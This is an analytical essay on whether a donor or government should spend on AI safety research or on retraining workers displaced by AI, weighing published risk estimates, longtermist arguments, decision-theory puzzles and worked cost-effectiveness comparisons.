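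Some people inside AI companies give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), though Hubinger considers current models low-risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean something short of extinction.

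| Who | Year | Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, median | 2023 | The same, through failure to control AI | 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, median | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, median | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Rosenberg's worried group, median | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
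| Rosenberg's sceptical group, median | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Hubinger | 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |

Insiders know about systems that the public hasn't seen. But people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take jobs in safety, so a high risk estimate from the head of a safety team is less surprising than the same estimate from a randomly chosen researcher. Commercial pressure pushes estimates down, since a company gains little when an employee tells customers that AI might kill them.

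Even low estimates of the risk to life imply a very large harm. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a 1% risk that they all die is equivalent to a loss of $34 trillion. The lost pay in the Goldman scenario is equivalent to a risk of 0.03% to 0.05%. Including workers' shortened lives, at the highest values above, brings the total harm from job losses to about $5.7 trillion, equivalent to a risk of 0.17%. The superforecasters' estimate is more than twice that, although it runs to 2100 and some of the danger would come after many people alive today have died. Rosenberg's sceptics put the risk at 0.12%, which makes the two harms about the same size.

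So the harm to workers is larger only if the risk of catastrophe is below roughly one in 600, or if AI displaces many more people than Goldman expects. This compares only the size of the harms, and a donor also has to consider how much of each her money could prevent.

### How far to trust a number nobody can check

About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year. An analyst who forecasts next year's total can soon check it against the actual figure, and after ten years people can judge from her record whether to trust her. Someone who forecasts a 10% chance of human extinction by 2036 gets no such feedback. She already thinks survival is likely, so surviving until then would reveal little about whether 10% was the right estimate, and if extinction happens, no one will be left to check.

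Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these numbers. Forecasters normally count past cases or work from a well-tested theory. They have neither for AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider the percentages hunches that look like measurements. The change from 5% to 10% with different wording supports their view.

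Replacing the hunches with zero would be a mistake, though, because zero is also an estimate, and it requires more confidence than even Rosenberg's sceptics have. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 5% chance that the worried group is right and a 95% chance that the sceptics are. Her estimate should be 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.12%, or about 1.1%. It would be close to the sceptics' 0.12% only if she were almost certain that the worried group is wrong.

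If she trusts both groups equally, she could take the ordinary average of their estimates, which is about 10%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, because a single extreme answer affects it less. That gives about 1.5%. The choice between two reasonable ways of averaging changes the answer nearly sevenfold, which doesn't happen with estimates of road deaths. She would do well to favour grants that would still look good if the probability were a tenth of her best estimate.

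Forecasters have a poor track record on related questions. In Karger's tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2035 and the specialists expected it around 2030, but it happened in 2025. The superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, were also further off about the speed of progress. On jobs the error went the other way. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected more displacement by now than there has been. Forecasters may underestimate how quickly AI's abilities will improve, while insiders may overestimate how quickly it will affect the economy.

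### What the timing does to each cause

METR, an outside evaluator, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can do, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the length of task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks, public models reach up to 27 hours. At that pace, the figure would grow tenfold in a year, to about seven working weeks, and a hundredfold in two years, to more than a full working year, at about the time a two-year course starting now would end. But these are mostly software tasks, many with answers that a computer can check, so the trend may not apply to work such as a payroll clerk's phone calls with people whose timesheets are wrong.

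The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, made its forecast dates much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the forecasters now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, so an error in that estimate would affect the rest of the forecast. The dates could also become later again, given how much they changed in one update.

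Businesses are changing much more slowly than the models. Around 70% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia have adopted AI, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. But in the OECD's latest survey of nearly 70,000 adults, fewer than 10% used generative AI for work every day (Nairametrics, *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge*, 2026). Many companies use basic tools for isolated tasks and haven't reorganised anything around them.

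That delay protects workers more than it protects against catastrophe. Millions of employers have to change how they work before AI can displace a tenth of the workforce, but a loss of control could begin with a single system at one company, before any customer has used it. If the AI Futures Project is right, the worst danger could therefore come before most of the job losses.

Fast progress would favour grants to safety teams that already exist over grants to students who won't finish a doctorate until 2032.

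It would also shorten the useful life of new skills. As calculated earlier, Year Up returns 67 cents per dollar if a graduate's new job lasts two years and $1.66 if it lasts five. If the two are equally likely, the expected return is $1.16. The course no longer covers its cost if the chance of the job lasting only two years is above two in three.

If AI progresses more slowly, people working on both causes would have time to learn, but training providers would gain more because they can run trials. If a trial enrolled former office workers in 2027, researchers could have two years of earnings data by about 2030, and funders could then expand the courses that worked. If advanced AI is 15 years away, graduates of those courses would have a decade to use what they learned.

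## Whether future people and small probabilities should count

The harms compared so far fall on people alive today or about to start work. Longtermists think this comparison leaves out most of what is at stake, because far more people could live in the future than are alive now, and extinction would prevent them from ever existing.

### The longtermist argument

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by being slow to settle other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives with every second of delay.

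Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed, although the previous point looks like a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1% of the time available, while extinction would waste all of it. A utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of wellbeing, should accept that delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

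Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, make the argument without relying on other stars. Their most cautious estimate supposes that humanity lasts about a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives in each century. That makes 100 trillion future lives. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the coming century, which they consider very conservative, and estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes:

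- Fall in risk: 1% of 0.1%, or 1 in 100,000
- Future lives saved on average: 100 trillion ÷ 100,000, or 1 billion
- Cost per life: $1

Greaves and MacAskill use malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, as a rough limit on what money can achieve in the near term. By this comparison, safety spending is 4,000 times more cost-effective. Their main estimate of the future population, which allows for space settlement and conscious computers, is ten billion times larger than the cautious one.

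Most spending can't be judged by its effects on the far future, because those effects fade or become impossible to foresee. A clerk's retraining may help her children, but nobody can predict how it will affect people in the year 12000. Extinction is permanent, and rule by an AI system could be nearly permanent, since software can copy itself and doesn't age. Help for workers would matter on the same scale only if it changed who ends up controlling society.

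The 1% is the least certain number, and Greaves and MacAskill admit they have no hard evidence for it. It also dates from a time when the only major foundation focused on the problem spent less than $30 million a year on it, so another $1 billion may achieve less now. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments support a minimal longtermism but do not make the case for very large spending.

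The argument also fails for anyone who values a life less simply because it comes later. At a discount of 1% a year, the 100 trillion future lives count as only about ten billion, and the cost per life rises from $1 to $10,000. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount would defeat their argument, but almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38% agreed that this discount rate should be zero.

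### Whether extinction harms people who never exist

On a person-affecting view, an act is bad only if it is bad for someone. People who are never born can't be worse off than they would have been, so the calculation leaves out the 100 trillion future lives and counts only the deaths of the eight billion people alive today. The $1 billion in the example then saves a life for every $12,500, about three times the cost of saving one with malaria nets.

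Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2003. If extinction took about 40 years from each living person, it would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, and preventing it would be "very important but not completely dominating". A donor who holds this view has to compare particular grants, as with any other cause.

But an AI catastrophe might not prevent future people from existing. Greaves and MacAskill describe outcomes in which an AI system, or a dictator who controls one, rules over a very large population of humans or digital minds. Preventing that would make future lives better without necessarily changing how many there are. Someone who sees no duty to create happy people may still think it wrong to create miserable ones.

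A strict person-affecting view doesn't allow even this comparison, because different people would be born in the two futures, and nobody would be better off in one than in the other. The same reasoning would undermine most of the case for acting on climate change. Nearly everyone a warmer climate will harm after 2100 is not yet born, and any serious climate policy changes who meets whom and which children they have. People who still think governments should act on climate change already give future people some weight.

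Person-affecting views could also justify taking more risk. Bostrom points out that if advanced technology could greatly extend people's lives, those alive now would lose a great deal by waiting for it. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the population, die each year. If AI could have saved all of them, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now living. This is a reason to be wary of pausing AI development, but not of safety research that can go on alongside it.

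### If the danger never ends

In *High risk, low reward*, Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad argues that a higher estimate of existential risk can weaken the case for reducing it. If every later century is as dangerous as this one, people who survive this one will probably not last much longer. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) notes that people often assume a higher estimate strengthens the case.

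Let r be the chance of extinction in each century, and suppose it never changes. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is the sum of these chances:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r

If humanity faces the same extinction risk, r, every century, it can expect to survive for (1 − r) ÷ r centuries. That is four centuries at a risk of 20% and 999 at 0.1%, and for small risks it is close to 1/r. If survival through the present century were guaranteed, humanity would get that century plus an expected (1 − r) ÷ r more, which adds up to exactly 1/r. Lowering this century's risk by an amount f is therefore worth f × 1/r centuries.

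The table applies this to the $1 billion that lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, with ten billion lives in each century.

| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Future lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 billion | $1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 million | $10 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 million | $100 |
| 20% | 5 | 500,000 | $2,000 |

The top row matches the cautious estimate of a million years. In the bottom row, the same reduction in risk is worth 2,000 times less. Assuming that civilisation keeps getting better raises this value less than one might expect. Even if the hundredth century from now is worth 10,000 times as much as this one, and later ones even more, humanity is very unlikely to survive that long at a risk of 20% a century.

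However, a large risk may be easier to reduce than a small one. If $1 billion removes 1% of this century's risk, r, whatever its level, the reduction is 0.01 × r, and its value is 0.01 × r × 1/r, or a hundredth of a century. That is 100 million lives at $10 each, whatever the value of r. Thorstad's argument therefore rules out the astronomical estimates, but if the 1% figure is right, safety spending still saves lives far more cheaply than malaria nets. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, and the argument does not affect any case based on people alive today.

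Longtermists can also reply that the risk will fall. Perhaps humanity is in a dangerous period because it hasn't yet learned to manage powerful new technologies, and will be much safer afterwards. Suppose the risk is 20% a century now and drops to 0.1% later, and that a project removes a tenth of this century's risk. The project is worth 16 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty, which is the same as if the danger never ended. Similarly, a person with a 20% daily chance of dying should do everything possible to survive if the danger lasts only for the weekend, but if it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does today.

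Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes one of the better arguments that it will. He argues that as societies get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that most of the danger comes from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries tend to leave each other to pay for protecting everyone. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but an AI that had taken over the Earth could probably overpower a few colonists on Mars.

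Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a system able to manage the other risks. If so, getting AI right would be worth far more than the bottom row of the table suggests. But this would also mean giving the system enormous power, which is much of what people who worry about AI want to avoid.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

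Suppose someone can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a billion billion. The gamble saves a million people on average, so it has the higher expected value, although it will almost certainly save nobody. Critics call it fanatical to give up so much for so small a chance. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible objections to their argument.

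Avoiding fanaticism is hard. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for one with about a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal because it multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the odds. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is less than one in a billion trillion.

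Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory about such choices has at least one of three uncomfortable features:

- A reckless theory gives up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough prize.
- A timid theory sometimes refuses a slightly riskier option however much larger the prize is.
- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

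Recklessness lets any chance of an infinite payoff outweigh every finite one. A reckless donor would have to value a preacher's promise of eternal bliss above saving any number of lives, as long as she gave the promise some chance of being true. Timidity has stranger consequences than it first appears to. Consider a machine that has a 10% chance of being switched on and would then save 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000, but with a 1% chance that it malfunctions and saves only 999. The engineer then offers 100,000, or 998 after a malfunction, and continues until a malfunction would save nobody. Each step is clearly an improvement, yet a timid theory can rank the final machine no higher than the original, because it has a slightly lower chance of saving anyone.

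Timid theories also make decisions depend on irrelevant facts. If there is a limit to how much good the world can contain, a donor might have to find out how many happy people once lived in distant galaxies before she could say how much it matters to help people here. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold doesn't work either, because any outcome can be divided into many slightly different versions, each improbable enough to ignore.

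How much this matters for AI safety depends on which part of the calculation uses small probabilities. In the example, $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, and wearing a seat belt to guard against that smaller risk isn't considered fanatical. The estimate of 100 trillion future lives doesn't depend on an improbable future, but the larger estimates do. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds so many expected lives that it outweighs every more ordinary future. A donor who dislikes fanaticism can ignore these scenarios and keep the cautious estimate.

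The problem is harder for small donors. By the same figures, a $10,000 gift has a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. But if 100,000 people each dismissed a chance that small, they would together turn down the $1 billion project. Most people don't dismiss voting on these grounds, even though one ballot hardly ever decides the result.

### Preferring known odds

Randomised trials have measured what some training courses achieve, whereas estimates for safety research are mostly guesses. Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, therefore seems to favour helping workers. In the standard example, one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins.

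However, a bet with unknown odds can make someone's overall position more certain. Suppose a woman will already receive $100 if the ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. If she adds a bet that pays $100 if the same ball is black, she gets $100 either way. A similar bet on the known urn would leave her unsure how much she will get.

Safety research could have a similar effect. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is between 0.12% and 20%, the medians of Rosenberg's sceptical and worried groups, and a programme removes a tenth of it. The programme's effect is very uncertain, since it could lower the risk by anywhere from 0.012 to 2 percentage points. But it narrows the range of possible risks to between 0.108% and 18%, and it helps most if the danger is greatest. Ambiguity aversion counts against the programme only if the donor cares about being certain of her own contribution rather than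 about how things turn out for everyone.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) think caring about one's own contribution in this way conflicts with genuine benevolence. In one of their examples, a rescuer hopes a landslide is severe because he could then save six people instead of two, even though 14 others would die instead of one. Many donors have a milder version of this attitude, which Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* describes as an aversion to doing no tangible good, or to causing harm. This aversion is a common reason for preferring poverty relief to safety research. By contrast, a donor who is cautious about the state of the world has more reason than others to guard against the worst outcomes.

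This defence assumes that safety research doesn't increase the risk. If the programme could either cut the risk by a tenth or, by speeding up AI, raise it by a tenth, the upper end of the range rises from 20% to 22%, and a donor who dislikes ambiguity has a good reason not to fund it. Greaves and MacAskill regard ambiguity aversion as irrational in any case, though some philosophers defend it.

### Moral reasons to favour workers

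Some people think a benefit of the same size matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. On this view, there is more reason to help a bookkeeper who has lost her job than to help the shareholders of the company that replaced her. The view gives less reason to put her ahead of safety research, because people killed at 30 in a catastrophe, or ruled by a hostile AI, would be worse off than almost any displaced worker. Giving priority to the worst off can therefore strengthen the case for prevention.

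Giving extra weight to the worst off also favours people much poorer than most displaced Americans. If the value of an extra dollar is roughly inversely proportional to income, a dollar is worth three times as much to a trainee earning $20,000 as to a clerk earning $60,000, and 20 times as much to someone living on $1,000 a year as to the trainee. A donor who gives great weight to the worst off should probably reject retraining in Ohio, and also safety research unless the catastrophe it might prevent is reasonably likely.

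Displaced workers have a stronger case under one version of contractualism, the view that an act is right if it can be justified to each person it affects. On this version, a donor compares people's claims one at a time and never adds up small benefits to many people. Suppose an AI safety grant lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. It would save 80,000 lives on average, but the benefit to each American is worth $100 at the value of a statistical life. A displaced clerk who would gain $28,661 from training, as Per Scholas trainees did over five years, has a far stronger claim than any one person the grant protects. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism then AMF* applies this reasoning to choices between causes, including the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which gives out bed nets.

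Greaves and MacAskill object that refusing to add up small benefits would excuse people from many things they ought to do. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could make any one stranger only a tiny bit safer, and the same is true of someone deciding whether to cut carbon emissions. They concede in a footnote that neither example involves abandoning identified people one could otherwise save.

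But this argument supports only help for people who have already lost their jobs, because nobody can yet identify most of the people pilot programmes would help. The result also depends on whether the donor compares claims before or after it is known whether a catastrophe will happen. Beforehand, each person's claim to protection is small. If the catastrophe does happen, everyone who dies has a stronger complaint than the clerk who missed a course. Contractualists disagree about which comparison is right.

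### If the risk is a percent or more

Many of these disputes matter much less if the risk is at least 1% and spending clearly lowers it. Suppose $1 billion would remove a hundredth of a 1% risk. Counting only people alive today, it would save a life for $1,250, less than a third of the cost with malaria nets. A donor could then support safety research without caring about unborn people or about whether later centuries are dangerous too. The risk would fall by 1 in 10,000, which is large enough that a government or a large foundation could hardly be called fanatical for funding the research.

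Whether spending lowers the risk by that much is a factual question that ethics can't answer. People would also still disagree about how much to spend, because a longtermist would keep funding projects long after they had stopped being worthwhile for people alive today. And they would still disagree about how much risk to accept to get AI's benefits sooner.

Moral claims that don't depend on adding up benefits would also remain. Someone who grew rich from automating bookkeeping may still owe bookkeepers compensation. And a donor who compares claims one person at a time would still help the clerk, because a good course could be worth much more to her than a 1-in-10,000 cut in the risk of death is worth to each American, which is about $1,000.

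## A worked comparison of a billion dollars spent each way

Suppose a donor must spend $1 billion on either the best available training for displaced workers or AI safety research. The comparison below counts only benefits to people alive today, so it leaves out the longtermist argument.

### The break-even point

Year Up costs $23,135 a person and raises earnings by $38,484 over five years, according to J-PAL's *Well-designed job training programs help people land higher-paying jobs*. This comparison rests on the generous assumption that these results would hold for tens of thousands more trainees.

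- Trainees: $1 billion ÷ $23,135 = about 43,200
- Extra earnings: 43,200 × $38,484 = $1.66 billion

The benefit of safety research depends on how many lives it protects and how much it lowers the risk to them. With 340 million Americans and $10 million for each life:

- Value of all American lives: 340 million × $10 million = $3.4 quadrillion
- Fall in risk worth $1.66 billion: $1.66 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion = 0.00000049, or about 1 in 2 million

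Safety research therefore does better if $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in two million. A reduction of that size would save 166 American lives on average.

This is harder when the risk is smaller, because the money has to remove a larger share of it. If the risk is 5%, the money has to remove about one part in 100,000 of it. If the risk is 1%, it has to remove one part in 20,000, and if the risk is 0.12%, the median estimate of Rosenberg's sceptics, it has to remove one part in 2,500.

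### Two assumptions about effectiveness

With no measurements to go on, a donor has to try out assumptions. In the baseline case of Jones, a year's American GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The first dollars do slightly better than that average, at a rate of 0.35 points per year of GDP:

- Share of a year's GDP: $1 billion ÷ $31 trillion = 1 in 31,000
- Fall in risk: 0.35 points ÷ 31,000 = 0.000011 points, or about 1 in 9 million
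- Value: $3.4 quadrillion ÷ 9 million = about $380 million

This is less than a quarter of what training achieves. It is also less than the research cost, so on this assumption the donor would do more good by giving displaced workers the $1 billion in cash.

The other assumption comes from the student's career calculator, in which each doubling of the total research done so far cuts the risk by 5% of its current level. Suppose the risk is 5% and a doubling costs $5 billion. The $5 billion is illustrative, but it is close to what the field's 15,000 researcher-years would have cost at $330,000 each.

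- Fall in risk from a doubling: 5% of 5% = 0.25 points
- Fall in risk from $1 billion, a fifth of a doubling: 0.05 points, or 1 in 2,000
- Value: $3.4 quadrillion ÷ 2,000 = $1.7 trillion

Now safety research beats training a thousandfold.

The two answers differ by a factor of about 4,500. The higher starting risk explains a factor of five, and the remaining factor of about 900 comes from different assumptions about how much a dollar achieves. In Jones's baseline, the first billion achieves little more than each of the thousands of billions after it, while under the doubling rule it adds a fifth to all the work the field has done so far.

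Jones's rough estimate that 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its size falls between them. If the world would otherwise spend $20 billion on safety over the next ten years, another $1 billion is 5% more and lowers the risk by 0.05% of its size. If the risk starts at 1%, that is a reduction of 1 in 200,000, about ten times the break-even point.

A donor who decides by average outcomes can choose safety research without believing the optimistic figure. If she thinks there is one chance in 1,300 that the doubling rule is right, and otherwise accepts Jones's baseline, the average fall in risk already reaches 1 in 2 million. Many donors will feel uneasy about letting so small a chance decide where $1 billion goes, but that concern doesn't apply to someone who gives the doubling rule a 10% chance.

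### Changing the inputs

The table changes one input at a time. The last two columns show which option does more good under each assumption about effectiveness.

| Change | Value of $1 billion of training | Fall in risk needed to match it | Jones's baseline (1 in 9 million) | Doubling rule (1 in 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.66 billion | 1 in 2 million | Training | Safety |
| Training has no effect | $0 | Any | Safety | Safety |
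| New jobs last two years instead of five | $0.67 billion | 1 in 5.1 million | Training | Safety |
| Each trainee gives up $8,000 of pay during the course, and a quarter of the gains come at other job seekers' expense | $0.90 billion | 1 in 3.8 million | Training | Safety |
| A dollar counts three times as much for a low-paid trainee | $4.99 billion | 1 in 680,000 | Training | Safety |
| Lives worldwide count, at $10 million each | $1.66 billion | 1 in 48 million | Safety | Safety |
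| 30% chance that safety work raises the risk by as much as it would have lowered it | $1.66 billion | 1 in 820,000 if it works | Training | Safety |
| 60% chance of the same | $1.66 billion | No amount is enough | Training | Training |

The $8,000 and the quarter are guesses. J-PAL's figure covers the five years after the course, so it doesn't subtract the pay trainees give up while they study.

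On Jones's baseline, counting lives outside the United States is the most important change. It multiplies the value of a given fall in risk by about 24, which is enough to put safety ahead. Safety stays ahead even if the donor values each foreign life at less than the full $10 million, as long as the value is above about $1.5 million.

Safety research also comes out ahead on Jones's baseline if training has no effect, but only because safety research returns 38 cents on the dollar and training returns nothing. Several smaller problems can together put safety research ahead too. If the new jobs last two years, trainees lose $8,000 each, and a quarter of the gains come at other people's expense, training returns only about 15 cents on the dollar.

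Under the doubling rule, only one change in the table reverses the ranking, which is a high chance that safety research does harm. Even with the sceptics' 0.12% risk, a 30% chance of harm and triple weight for trainees' earnings combined, safety research still does about three times as much good as training.

Unlike the other inputs, the chance of harm can make the average effect of safety research negative. If the good and bad effects are equally large, this happens when the chance of harm is above 50%, and spending more then makes things worse. Just below 50%, safety still comes out ahead under the doubling rule because its margin is so large. A donor who finds the doubling rule plausible should therefore worry less about the exact size of the benefit and more about whether a particular project could speed up dangerous AI.

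### A charity that saves lives abroad

If the donor cares about people everywhere, she could instead spend her $1 billion on malaria nets. At about $5,000 per life saved, the upper end of GiveWell's usual range, the nets would save about 200,000 people, most of them young children.

| Use of $1 billion | Fall in risk | Lives saved worldwide, on average | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research, Jones's baseline | 1 in 9 million | 890 | $1.1 million |
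| Safety research, Jones's rough estimate | 1 in 200,000 | 40,000 | $25,000 |
| Malaria nets | None | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| Safety research, doubling rule with a 0.75% risk | 1 in 13,000 | 600,000 | $1,700 |
| Safety research, doubling rule with a 5% risk | 1 in 2,000 | 4 million | $250 |

To beat nets, the research has to lower the risk by more than 1 in 40,000. That is about 50 times the reduction it needs to beat training when only American lives count. Jones's rough estimate of the reduction is well above the lower threshold but only about a fifth of the higher one.

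Training matches nets only if a child's life is worth at most about $8,300 of extra American pay ($1.66 billion ÷ 200,000). Tripling the weight on trainees' earnings raises that to about $25,000, which is 0.25% of the $10 million used above for an American life. A donor can have good reasons to favour displaced Americans, such as a duty to compensate them, but she can't easily argue that training does the most good per dollar.

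An extra $1 billion might save fewer lives per dollar than the money GiveWell already directs. If each additional life cost $10,000, nets would save 100,000 people and the bar for safety research would fall to 1 in 80,000. The rows in the table would stay in the same order.

### What the published models find

Few researchers have tried to rank causes as different as these with a single model. The most ambitious attempts come from the research group Rethink Priorities. Its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, released in 2023, compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk by the years of healthy life they add per $1,000.

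Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity instead of one number. The model draws 150,000 random combinations from these ranges and calculates a result for each. It also determines at random whether a project succeeds, achieves nothing or backfires, so a one-in-ten chance of success produces many failures and a few successes.

With inputs that Rethink Priorities found plausible, work on existential risk had by far the highest expected value over the long term. But 150,000 draws were too few to estimate that value. When the model allowed for a long future, the average switched between positive and negative from run to run and stabilized only after billions of draws. Most of the value came from rare draws in which humanity survived for a very long time and spread quickly through space.

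The model also treats its inputs as independent, which could be a serious mistake. If safety projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would have spread fastest, their expected value could be hugely negative. The break-even calculation avoids this problem by ignoring future people.

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) argue that counting future people equally doesn't settle the ranking either. They use standard models of population growth to challenge many philosophers' conclusion that a donor who counts people this way should put preventing extinction first.

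In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations according to a newer model. The model splits an assumed $200 million among funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, including an AI safety fund run by Longview Philanthropy. It scores each fund under fourteen worldviews, which differ on questions such as how much animals and the far future matter and how much risk a donor should take. It then allocates the money $2 million at a time, using several methods to reach a compromise between the worldviews, and lowers a fund's score as that fund receives more.

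The launch version gave 46% of the money to animal welfare. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* explains that some of this work helps very large numbers of animals cheaply, and that its effects are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. AI safety doesn't get all the money because many of its projects are speculative, and anyone even slightly cautious about long shots will tend to spread the money.

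Much of this comparison rests on judgement. For example, the launch model cut the value of all work outside AI by 40%, because AI might cause a catastrophe or make that work pointless. Rethink Priorities chose the figure after informally asking several people, some of them at AI companies. Raising the cut to 90% gave AI safety little extra money, because cautious worldviews still counted against projects with a small chance of success, however poor the alternatives looked.

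How extreme results are treated matters more for a donor who is unsure about the doubling rule. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a sceptical setting that counts most simulated results in full but gives less weight to the best 2.5%. Suppose a donor gives the doubling rule a 1% chance and Jones's baseline a 99% chance. With ordinary averaging, she would fund safety research. But all of the good results lie in the top 1%, so with a strict enough version of the sceptical setting, she would fund training. If she gave the doubling rule a 10% chance, most of the good results would count in full and she would fund safety research either way. Rethink Priorities admits that the 2.5% threshold is a judgement call.

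The model includes no fund for displaced workers, but its units allow a rough comparison. It measures income gains in doublings of one person's income for one year. Year Up raises pay by about 40%, or roughly half a doubling, so five years of gains for 43,200 people come to about 105,000 doublings. The same $1 billion spent on nets saves 200,000 lives. Training would therefore do as much good as nets only under a worldview that valued a year of doubled pay for one person at nearly two lives.

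One commenter on the launch announcement questioned the model's neutrality, saying that many of the researchers had previously worked on animal welfare or catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities replied that the commenter had misidentified the main contributors and that anyone can inspect the assumptions. Rethink Priorities has also received grants from Longview, which runs the AI fund it recommends. The model has directed little money so far. The first round distributed just over $700,000, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*.

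### Why a government might choose differently

A US labour department answers to American citizens and would normally count only American lives. On Jones's baseline, that restriction is enough to make training a better use of the money than safety research. It also rules out malaria nets, which a government would pay for from its foreign aid budget, if at all.

Unlike a donor, the government gets some of its money back, which raises Year Up's return to about $2.10 per dollar of net cost. Safety research then needs to lower the risk by 1 in 1.6 million, only slightly more than the earlier 1 in 2 million.

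Budget rules could matter more than this arithmetic. Where a legislature caps each department's annual spending, the whole $1 billion counts against this year's limit, while the extra tax from training arrives over five years and goes to the treasury. The department therefore has little reason to care that training partly pays for itself. Safety research fares worse because a lower chance of extinction never appears in the accounts as revenue or savings. Officials could include it in a cost-benefit analysis, but that wouldn't let the department spend more.

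Voters also see the two programmes differently. If the 43,200 trainees were spread evenly, each of the 435 congressional districts would have about 100, and its representative could meet them before the next election. If safety research saved 166 Americans on average, nobody could tell who they were.

Public support doesn't guarantee funding, even for protection against a danger that people understand. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of Americans said asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% opposed it. Yet when Congress told NASA in 2005 to find at least 90% of the larger objects passing near Earth by 2020, Congress initially provided little of the money needed. If a government valued each life saved by safety research at the $0.75 million implied by its asteroid spending, the research would have to lower the risk by 1 in 150,000 to match training. Jones's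 rough estimate of 1 in 200,000 falls slightly short of that, but a private donor who valued each life at $10 million would consider the same research an excellent investment.

Governments sometimes spend heavily on distant dangers. Lashkari puts American spending on limiting climate change at 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP, which would be roughly $190 billion to $370 billion a year. But Lashkari notes that climate change has more predictable trends and more concrete harms than an AI catastrophe. That makes it easier to ask voters to pay for a sea wall than for AI safety research.

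Free-riding also matters more to a government than to a donor, since a finance minister may have to explain to voters why they are paying to protect other countries. Chevalier warns that if the United States restricted AI development instead, countries that want faster growth might respond by taking more risks.

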